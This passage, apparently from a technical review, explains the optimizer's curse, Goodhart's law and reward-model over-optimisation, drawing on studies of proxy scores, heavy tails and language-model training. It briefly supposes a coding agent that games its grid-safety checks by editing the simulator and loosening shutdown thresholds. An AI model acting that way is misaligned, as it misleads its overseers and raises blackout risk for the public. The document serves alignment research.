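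With 16 selection questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the separate ones. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a related test with 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite was real. The average measured lead was off by 5.0 points, but shrinking the leads brought it to within 0.6 points of the true average. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

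Hu and Tang also tested whether corrections led to better choices. After the first round, most rewrites made the instructions worse, so the prior mean m for a rewrite's effect is negative. Using the shrinkage formula, a rewrite is worth keeping only if its posterior mean is above zero, which for independent errors means

measured gain > −m λ²/σ²

For example, if rewrites lower accuracy by 3 points on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise is 6 points, a rewrite should need a measured gain of more than 12 points. Yet over whole runs, a rule built on this principle did no better than keeping whatever scored higher. A rule that required each winner to score higher again on the other half of the questions did no better either. One possible reason is that luck also inflates the current version's score. Later rewrites are scored on the same questions and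 have to beat that score, so it may already act as a threshold. Hu and Tang's experiments don't establish how much this contributes.

### Corrections in online experiments

Technology companies regularly face the optimizer's curse when they run A/B tests, which show a change to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. The companies launch the changes that did well and add up the measured gains, which tend to be too high. A prior estimated from past tests can correct these gains, but if the tests are equally noisy, a normal prior shrinks every estimate by the same proportion. If it halves the other estimates, it also halves the estimate for a rare success that really is large.

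The hybrid method in the full version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) gives each test its own prior variance. When the prior mean is zero, this variance is (V² + τ)/4, where V is the measured effect and τ is the variance estimated from past tests. A larger measured effect therefore gets a wider prior and keeps a larger share of its value. If τ and the noise variance are both 1, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 9.6, compared with 5 under the ordinary formula.

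The same flexibility is a disadvantage when the normal prior is right. In the example with 100 options, an estimate of 3.55 would shrink only to 2.74 instead of the correct 1.77. In simulations, Mudd and colleagues likewise found that ordinary shrinkage did best when the prior was correct, while the hybrid was more robust when the prior was wrong. On 167 experiments that Meta had repeated, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error of the raw estimates by 12% and the hybrid reduced it by 21%. The raw estimates' 90% intervals already covered 92% of the results, so in this sample shrinkage made the estimates more accurate but did not make the intervals more reliable.

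Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, argue that the right correction depends on what the decision-maker needs. They separate two kinds of overstatement, measured against the chosen option's true value and against the best option's true value. The difference between them is exactly the regret:

(estimate − chosen option's value) − (estimate − best option's value) = regret

In Smith and Winkler's example with a separation of 1, the two overstatements are 0.54 and 0.22, and the regret is the difference between them, 0.32. Changing the reported estimate can reduce either overstatement, but reducing the regret requires choosing a different option.

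In Berman and colleagues' simulations, choosing the option with the highest uncorrected average worked best whenever the options truly differed, because this method uses all the data for the choice. Cross-fitting was best at predicting the winner's value when the options were similar. It chooses the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another, then swaps the parts. When the options were far apart, the uncorrected estimate had the least bias. Correction can do harm when a company is deciding whether to replace an existing product, because removing the bias usually makes an estimate noisier, and the company may no longer be able to tell whether the new version is better.

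### Gains that only a model has measured

Some decisions are made separately for each person, such as which city to send a refugee to. Nobody can observe how the same person would have fared in another city, so researchers often train a model to predict it, choose the assignments the model rates highest, and use predictions again to estimate the improvement. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found that 53 of 55 papers on such decisions in the journal *Management Science* evaluated their policies this way.

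Bastani and colleagues then simulated refugee placement in a world where no policy could beat random assignment. The standard method still estimated employment gains of about 60%, within the 22% to 75% that published studies had reported for real data. This doesn't prove that the published gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the teams behind those studies made new estimates without a predictive model, and Bastani and colleagues report that these rigorously established gains.

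Training one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it removes errors caused by random noise, but two models of the same type can still share a bias. For example, suppose few refugees with a certain profession ever went to a city where they would do badly. Both models would pull their predictions for this rare combination towards the average, so the second would repeat the first one's mistake. The chemist would have the same problem after picking a setting with a surrogate fitted to half the runs and checking it with another that has the same kernel but is fitted to the other half. To measure the setting's score, the chemist would have to run the reactor again.

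If past assignments were random, inverse probability weighting can evaluate a new policy without a model. It uses only people whose actual assignment matches the one the policy would have chosen, and divides each outcome by the probability of that assignment. With two equally likely options, about half the outcomes count, each at double weight. The estimate is unbiased if none of these outcomes were used to choose the policy. But with many options, few assignments match, so the estimate becomes very noisy and even a good policy may fail a significance test.

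Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, take this later test into account when choosing the policy. Their method calculates a range of policies, from the one with the largest expected gain to the one most likely to pass the test, and lets the decision-maker pick. The policy most likely to pass stays close to the original random assignment and makes a small improvement. In simulations, the method found policies with statistically convincing improvements where ordinary optimisation did not. Choosing a policy that is more likely to pass always means giving up some expected gain, so the method is most useful to an organisation that won't adopt a policy without a significant test result.

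## How optimising a score separates it from the goal

Fresh runs at the chosen setting correct the optimizer's curse but not specification error. If the chemist's detector counts a by-product as product, the search will still favour settings that make a lot of the by-product.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, observing that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the version that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

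### Why more runs don't reveal the error

When repeated runs average 84%, the chemist can't tell whether the whole 84% is product or part of it is by-product. Both explanations predict the same readings, so by Bayes' theorem a thousand more runs would not change the odds between them.

The readings can raise suspicion only when combined with outside knowledge. For example, a yield of 104% must be wrong because no reaction can convert more than all of its starting material. Without such knowledge, more runs can make the problem worse, because as the surrogate gets better at predicting the reading, it also gets better at finding the settings where by-product inflates the reading most.

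*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that some specification error is unavoidable, because nobody can translate everything a developer wants into a formal objective. It distinguishes this error from those that would remain even with a perfect objective, which come from the limits of the model, the data and the training process.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a score can separate it from the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

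The regressional effect is the simplest. A high score is partly due to the goal and partly due to everything else that affects the score, so selecting for the score selects for both. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates may be better than average but are unlikely to be the best players available. Bayes' theorem can correct for this effect, as the shrinkage formula corrected for noise, if we know how the score and the goal vary together.

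An extremal effect occurs when the search reaches options unlike those in which the relationship between the score and the goal was first observed. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so the usual link between measured wind speed and damage fails in a severe storm. This can also happen without a faulty instrument, if a simple formula fits the ordinary range well but leaves out terms that matter only at the extremes.

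A causal effect occurs when an action changes the score without advancing the goal. Grades normally rise as students learn, but a teacher can also raise them by altering the records, without students learning more.

An adversarial effect requires a second party with different goals. For example, in a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

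*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because ordinary regression to the mean reduces the benefit of a high score, whereas Goodhart wrote about a relationship that collapses. The mathematics below shows when each happens.

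### Normal errors and heavy tails

The usual model is

score = goal + error

where the error is the specification error, and the chemist knows the score exactly. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As with the noisy estimates earlier, half of the winning score is then goal, on average. The winner's goal averages 1.77 when the chemist picks the highest score among 100 options, 2.29 among 1,000 and 2.72 among 10,000. It keeps rising, though more and more slowly.

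The score becomes less informative among the highest-scoring options. Its correlation with the goal is 0.71 across all options but only about 0.25 among the top one in 1,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that with normal errors this correlation approaches zero extremely slowly as the selection gets stricter.

Errors from other distributions can have much worse effects. The table shows why by comparing a good option, with a goal value of 1, and a bad option, with a goal value of 0. It gives how many times as likely the good option is to score above a threshold t, which requires an error above t − 1 for the good option and above t for the bad one. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the power-law errors exceed any value x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

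| Threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

With normal errors, raising the threshold increases the good option's advantage. With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same. With power-law errors, it disappears as the threshold rises, because an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99. Nearly every option with an extremely high score then has that score because of a huge error, and it does no better on the goal than a random pick.

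*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results when the goal and the error are independent. If the tail of the error distribution falls off faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value of options above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning it falls off more slowly than any exponential, that average returns to its unselected value. The heavy-tailed result also requires the goal to have a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, plus a technical condition on the error's tail.

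El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a goal that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With exponential errors that average 0.1, their formula gives an average goal that levels off at 0.90 as the score rises. With power-law errors, the average goal rises at first and then falls back to 0.5, the same as for a random pick. If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, the highest scores remain reliable because an extreme score usually comes from an extremely good option.

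An ordinary correlation between the score and the goal does not show which case applies. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough limits, with a correlation of 0.99 and normal errors in the score, a chemist could select the top one in 50 billion candidates before the correlation faded. If the errors followed a power law, selecting fewer than the top 14% might already be counterproductive.

As long as the error is independent of the goal, though, this kind of selection can't lower the average goal value below that of a random pick. An option with a higher goal value needs a smaller error to pass any threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse option. The average can fall below that of a random pick only if large errors are more common among bad options.

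### One faulty reading in a thousand

The same problem can occur without a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the goal is standard normal and the score usually equals it, but one option in 1,000 triggers a fault that makes the instrument read 100. The fault is unrelated to the option's quality. If none of n options is faulty, the chemist gets the best one. If any is faulty, the chemist picks a faulty option, whose goal averages 0. The expected goal is therefore

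0.999ⁿ × (average highest of n standard normal values)

For 1,000 options, this is 0.368 × 3.24 = 1.19. In the last column of the table below, the fault adds 100 to the option's true value instead of replacing it.

| Options screened | Average winning score, reading stuck at 100 | Average goal, reading stuck at 100 | Average goal, 100 added to true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
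| 100 | 11.8 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 64.4 | 1.19 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

With the stuck reading, the chemist does best by screening about 130 options. Beyond that, the winning score keeps rising while the winner's true value falls. When the fault instead adds 100 to the score, the winner's true value also falls at first but then partly recovers as the chemist screens more options. Among 10,000 options, about ten are faulty, and their scores still reflect differences in true value, so the chemist picks the best of those ten.

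A reading of 100 is easy to recognise as a mistake when all the others lie between −4 and 4. But a fault that produced a reading of 5 would do almost as much damage, since fewer than one correct reading in three million is that high. A small pilot study probably wouldn't reveal the fault, because 100 random options have a 90% chance of including no faulty reading.

The result is worse if the fault occurs mainly with bad options. If faulty options have an average goal value of −2 instead of 0, the stuck reading leaves the chemist with an expected goal value of −0.07 for 1,000 options and −2 for 10,000, both worse than picking at random.

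### When the error depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence in two cases. In one, the goal and the error are jointly normal with a mean of 0, variances a and b, and covariance c. Above a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the goal's variance a is larger than the error's variance b, the average goal keeps rising with the score, whatever the covariance c between the goal and the error. The average goal falls only if a + c is negative, and in that case the score and the goal are negatively correlated from the start. Jointly normal errors therefore cannot explain a goal that first rises and then falls.

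In their other case, the goal has a mean of 1 and can't go below 0, and worse options tend to have larger, heavy-tailed errors. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal towards its minimum. In one version of this model, the errors exceed x with probability 1/x², and the average goal above a score of 20 is only about 0.0025. The goal falls faster if the errors have a lighter tail, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a bad option. When the goal and the error are linked, the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine what happens to the goal.

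El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case where optimising the score makes the goal fall without limit, although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal. The errors have a heavier tail for worse options, which a test of only their average and variance would not detect.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee success either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, options with a goal value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The score is unbiased at every goal value. Yet almost all of the highest scores come from those options with errors, so the average goal value of the top scorers can't stay above 1 as the score cutoff rises without bound.

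Limiting the KL divergence from a starting distribution does not protect against heavy-tailed scores. With normal scores, a divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the average score by at most 0.55 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove that no such limit exists for heavy-tailed scores. Suppose a language model's outputs score above any value x greater than 1 with probability 1/x³. Training it so that 1% of its outputs score above 1,000 would raise the average score by about 15, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Training it so that one output in 100,000 scores above a million would raise the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If those extreme scores are errors, performance on the goal hardly changes.

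Kwa and colleagues also sampled the scores that two open reward models gave to text. Most of the samples looked approximately normal, and one was ambiguous. They regard this as evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed, since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail. If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of the goal, further optimisation should keep improving performance on the goal. In experiments with other reward models, that performance has fallen, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the error depends on the goal. They don't rule out heavy tails, which their search could have missed or which could occur only in the other models.

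### The geometry of sequential decisions

A robot chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, instead of a single option. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions and probabilities for the state that follows each action. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry of such problems to explain why performance on the goal can rise and then fall as the policy is optimised for a score.

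They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. Multiplying each frequency by the matching reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected total reward. If each frequency is a coordinate, every policy is a point, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the best policy is the point furthest in that direction. This point is always at a corner, though several corners may tie.

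Suppose a warehouse robot makes x deliveries and y empty scans an hour, and the software counts both as deliveries. The goal is x and the score is x + y. The robot can make at most 2 deliveries and 3 empty scans an hour, and a delivery takes twice as long as a scan, so 2x + y can't exceed 5.

The robot starts with half a delivery an hour and no empty scans. Increasing both equally raises the score fastest, until the robot runs out of time at 1.83 deliveries and 1.33 empty scans. From there, the score can rise only if the robot gives up deliveries, gaining two empty scans for each delivery lost. The search ends at 1 delivery and 3 empty scans. The score rises throughout the search, reaching 4, but the goal rises from 0.5 to 1.83 and then falls to 1.

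Karwowski and colleagues measure how wrong a reward is by the angle between its direction and the goal's, ignoring differences that can't affect how policies rank. If the angle is less than 90°, the early stages of optimisation almost always help the goal. Beyond a critical angle, which depends on the shape, the search ends at a different corner, and performance on the goal can fall on the way there. In the warehouse example, the angle is 45° and the critical angle is 27°, where two empty scans count as much as one delivery. If each scan counted as 0.4 of a delivery, the angle would be 22° and the search would end with 2 deliveries, the best possible result.

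In small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, Karwowski and colleagues found that optimising the score reduced performance on the goal in 19.3% of experiments. This shows that the effect isn't rare, but the figure isn't an estimate of how often real scores fail.

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined a proxy as unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected total reward while lowering the goal's. They proved that if every policy is available, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks policies in the same order as the goal. Otherwise, the two rewards increase in different directions across the set of possible policies, so a small step from the middle of that set can always raise one and lower the other.

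This is a very strict standard. With scans counted as 0.4, a robot that switched from one delivery to three empty scans would raise its score from 1 to 1.2 and make no deliveries, so the score is hackable. Yet a robot that maximised this score would make the most deliveries. The theorem rules out a guarantee that every increase in the score is harmless, but it doesn't imply that maximising the score will give a bad result. Useful unhackable proxies can also exist when only a finite list of policies is available.

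### Attributes that the score leaves out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that optimising a score that leaves out some of what people value can do arbitrarily large damage. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes the intuition behind their model, which is that such an omission can be catastrophic when resources are in full use.

Consider a kitchen with ten staff-hours a day to divide between cooking (a) and cleaning (b). The goal is log a + log b, so both matter, and each matters more as it gets scarcer. The score counts only cooking. At first the staff spend 2 hours on each and are idle for the other 6. Using the idle time to cook raises the goal from 1.39 to 2.77. After that, any extra cooking has to come out of cleaning:

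| Hours cooking (the score) | Hours cleaning | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The last hour of cooking adds an eighth or less to the score, while the goal falls without limit. This result depends on three features of the example: cooking and cleaning compete for the same hours, cleaning becomes more valuable as it gets scarce, and nothing stops the staff from cutting it to zero. Requiring one hour of cleaning a day would keep the goal at 2.20 or above. If idle time were unlimited, the score could rise without lowering the goal.

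*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds that proxies with catastrophic results exist for a wide class of environments and alignment tests, even in simple models where researchers can enforce strong guarantees. It acknowledges that this doesn't show that anyone is likely to end up with such a proxy. One way to estimate the likelihood would be to assume that training favours simple proxies, but a proxy's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

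Optimising a score that is nearly right everywhere cannot cause a large loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that if the score and the goal differ by at most ε for every available option, the option with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The bound is 2ε because the score can understate the best option by up to ε and overstate the chosen option by up to ε. For example, if the chemist's detector is never wrong by more than 6 points, the chosen setting is at most 12 points worse than the best one.

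It is difficult to limit the error for every available option, because an error that looks small in tests may be much larger for the options that a search finds. In the kitchen example, the error has no limit, because the goal has no lower limit while the score never exceeds 10.

### Catastrophe in a large space of outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the goal a proxy would have to contain for a highly capable agent to maximise the proxy safely. They consider objectives that rate outcomes regardless of how the agent produced them. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing safety simulations. The agent could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds for protective shutdowns, and pass the simulations by changing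 the simulator. Both changes would make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T that lies between two baselines. The first is the expected value of acting without any information about the environment or the goal. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the expected value when a highly capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to the goal. They expect this value to be much lower, because such an agent would rearrange the world in ways that people probably wouldn't like.

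Their main theorem gives the least information that a safe proxy must contain:

I ≥ (1/p) × KL(T ‖ q)

Here, I is the mutual information between the proxy and the goal, in bits. q is the lower baseline plus half a standard deviation, and the KL term compares a coin that lands heads with probability T to one that lands heads with probability q. For each outcome, a fully informed agent has a highest probability of bringing it about in each possible environment. Averaging that probability over the environments gives one number per outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers.

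The factor 1/p appears because the designer has to specify the proxy without knowing which outcomes are attainable. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the agent would have to go through about a million safe outcomes, on average, to find one it can bring about, and the proxy has to rank enough of them correctly.

For T = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the KL term is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about the goal. A person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so collecting that information would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. If p is one in a billion, it would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

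Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement, millions or billions of terabytes, because fully describing a single outcome might take terabytes. But their formula measures the information needed to find some safe outcome, not to describe one completely. With T = 0.5, the KL term reaches a terabyte only if q is about 1/2^(16 trillion). Whether q is that small depends on how rare acceptable futures are among all possible ones, which they don't estimate.

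The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad would not help predict whether the next one is. This is its least realistic assumption, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation. They also prove a version in which outcomes form clusters and all outcomes in a cluster have the same value. They argue that clusters may be as hard to attain as single outcomes, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable together.

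That argument is reasonable for narrow clusters but not for broad ones. Suppose the only clusters were years with a major blackout and years without one. A capable agent could almost always bring about at least one of these, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to about 2.3 bits. The theorem would then no longer rule out that a few bits are enough, though it wouldn't prove that they are. The strength of the result therefore depends on how well a proxy can generalise from the outcomes people have judged to those they haven't.

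The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the environment and finds the policy that exactly maximises the proxy. It assumes that what people value is independent of what the agent can attain, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment and never revises it. Marklund and colleagues note that many current systems have fixed parameters after training and don't explicitly maximise an objective when in use, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. They also prove that limited optimisation of a suitable proxy can do better than acting without information, even if the proxy contains very little information about the goal.

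"Catastrophic" in this theorem means a low expected value on the designer's scale, which is not necessarily a disaster for humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a flawed objective isn't enough to establish an existential outcome. Anyone who claims that such an outcome would follow also has to identify the mechanism, explain how deployment would let the system have such large effects, and show why the relevant safeguards would fail.

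## What experiments on over-optimisation have found

The theory gives conditions under which the goal rises and then falls as a search pushes up the proxy score, but developers can't use it to predict when the goal will start to fall for a particular reward model. To find that point, someone has to measure both the proxy and the goal repeatedly as the optimisation pressure grows. If the goal is human approval, this takes a very large number of human judgements.

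### A gold model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human judgements by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its output, the gold score, as the goal, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

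One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidate answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Results for a single question are erratic like this, but averages over many questions rise and then fall smoothly.

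Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The average gold score starts at zero, and setting the slope of each formula to zero gives its peak:

| Method | Gold score | Peak | Height of the peak | Whole gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/2β | α²/4β | d = α/β |
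| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | βe^(α/β − 1) | d = e^(α/β) |

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 candidates. The gain there is one standard deviation of the gold score. The whole gain would be lost at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million candidates. Lowering β to 0.2 moves the peak to about 1,400 candidates and raises the gain there to 1.25 standard deviations.

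Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β for both methods, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as much new data improved it substantially.

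Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher gold score. The experiment compared only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a limit on divergence that works for one method can't simply be applied to the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Penalising divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

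Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not make the gold score fall.

If so, a developer might delay the fall in gold score by collecting new comparisons during training and fitting a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score, or about 1.39βd for four rounds. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which they did not test.

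### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on human comparisons of answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. One might expect DPO to avoid over-optimisation because it has no separate reward model to exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method and size, they tried seven settings of the coefficient that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

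Models that could move far from the starting point performed best about a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Correcting for the length of the summaries did not prevent the decline, so the models were not just exploiting a preference for long summaries.

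Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula describes it better.

The decline was hard to detect from the usual training statistics. For models of a given size, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy in separating preferred from rejected answers was clearly related to the win rate. A developer would need an outside judge to find the peak, and GPT-4 is only a proxy for human readers.

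### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model is trained on M comparisons and the optimised language model stays within a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

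This result follows from a simple model in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each answer has probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. Two separate limits apply to the gain.

The KL budget limits it to σ√(2K), as in Mroueh's bound. The data impose the other limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. Nothing is known about the remaining answers, so choosing one of them yields an average gold score. The best that anyone can do is to pick the highest of about 2pM normal values, whose average is at most about σ√(2 log 2pM). Combining the two limits gives

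gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, giving 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and they enlarged it by adding prompts. They then applied best-of-n to 128 other prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates for each, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

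For the 0.6-billion proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten training sets. A line in √M explained 80.3% and a line in M only 57.1%, so the returns to extra data clearly diminish fast. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, because a line in log M explained 99.0%, and the two are almost linear functions of each other between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the two larger proxies and error-free labels, √(log M) did fit significantly better than log M.

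Aouad and colleagues also added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The formula then explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, though log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. An idealised version of reinforcement learning, which reweighted the sampled answers by their proxy scores, gave results similar to best-of-n.

The formula implies that developers should raise the KL budget only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n means ten times as many candidates. If p were 1 in 100, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the limit on the gain only modestly, from 4.2 to 4.7 standard deviations.

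The formula is less useful for choosing the first budget. In the same example with 300,000 comparisons, the data become the tighter limit at 8.7 nats, or about 16,000 candidates. But the proof that some method can make use of a larger budget covers only budgets up to log(p√(2M)), which is 2.0 nats, or about 20 candidates. Nobody knows p for a real dataset either. A developer therefore has to find the peak for one dataset by testing, and can then use the formula as a guide when the dataset grows.

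Even that guidance is partly untested, since Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but not the budget where it occurs. The formula also levels off instead of falling, because it describes the best possible use of the data. With an ordinary reward model, the search may find worse answers once the budget is too large. The experiments enlarged the dataset only by adding prompts, so they don't show whether more comparisons for the same prompts would help as much.

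Neither Gao and colleagues' experiment nor this one used human labels to measure over-optimisation. The gold model defines the goal, so its difference from human judgement cannot appear in the curves. If the gold model and the proxy both score confident answers too highly, optimisation would produce more confident answers and the gold score would keep rising, even if people liked the answers less. Gao and colleagues warn that substantial correlation between reward models could make their results misleading for real training. Performance on the developer's actual goal may therefore peak before the gold score does.

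### Molecules, proteins and materials

Chemists face the same problem when they search for drug candidates using a model that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a disease target. Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether optimisation exploits quirks of such a model. They split each of three small datasets in half and trained three random forests, which rate a molecule by the share of decision trees that classify it as active. One forest guided the search, and the other two were controls. The first control was trained on the same half of the data with a different random seed, and the second was trained on the other half.

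As three different search algorithms raised the first forest's score, the scores from the two controls stalled at much lower levels and sometimes fell, although all three forests were about equally accurate. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search had found features linked to activity only in the first forest or only in its half of the data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) reproduced the result in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* but disputed the explanation. Before training, they set aside a tenth of each dataset. They then scored these molecules, which no search had influenced, and their close chemical relatives. The forests' scores already differed for the molecules that scored highest with the first forest. On one dataset, molecules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the first forest scored less than 0.2 with the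 forest trained on the other half of the data.

Langevin and colleagues used these molecules to calculate the range of control scores to expect at each level of the first score. The control scores during the search did not fall below that range, so the forests' original disagreement could explain the whole gap. They then built tasks on which the forests agreed better from the start, and the gap did not appear.

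If Langevin and colleagues are right, the search was no worse than picking the top-rated molecules from a list, and the gap was an ordinary optimizer's curse. The predicted activity is too high either way, but the remedy differs. Better data would remove most of the gap if they are right, whereas a search that exploits a model's quirks may find new ones in a better model. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out such exploitation. Their datasets were very small, and one contained only 40 active molecules. Nobody made the molecules in these tests, so the controls show only that the models disagreed.

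Langevin and colleagues also note that the generated molecules tend to be unstable or impossible to synthesise. This is a specification error, because the score covered only activity.

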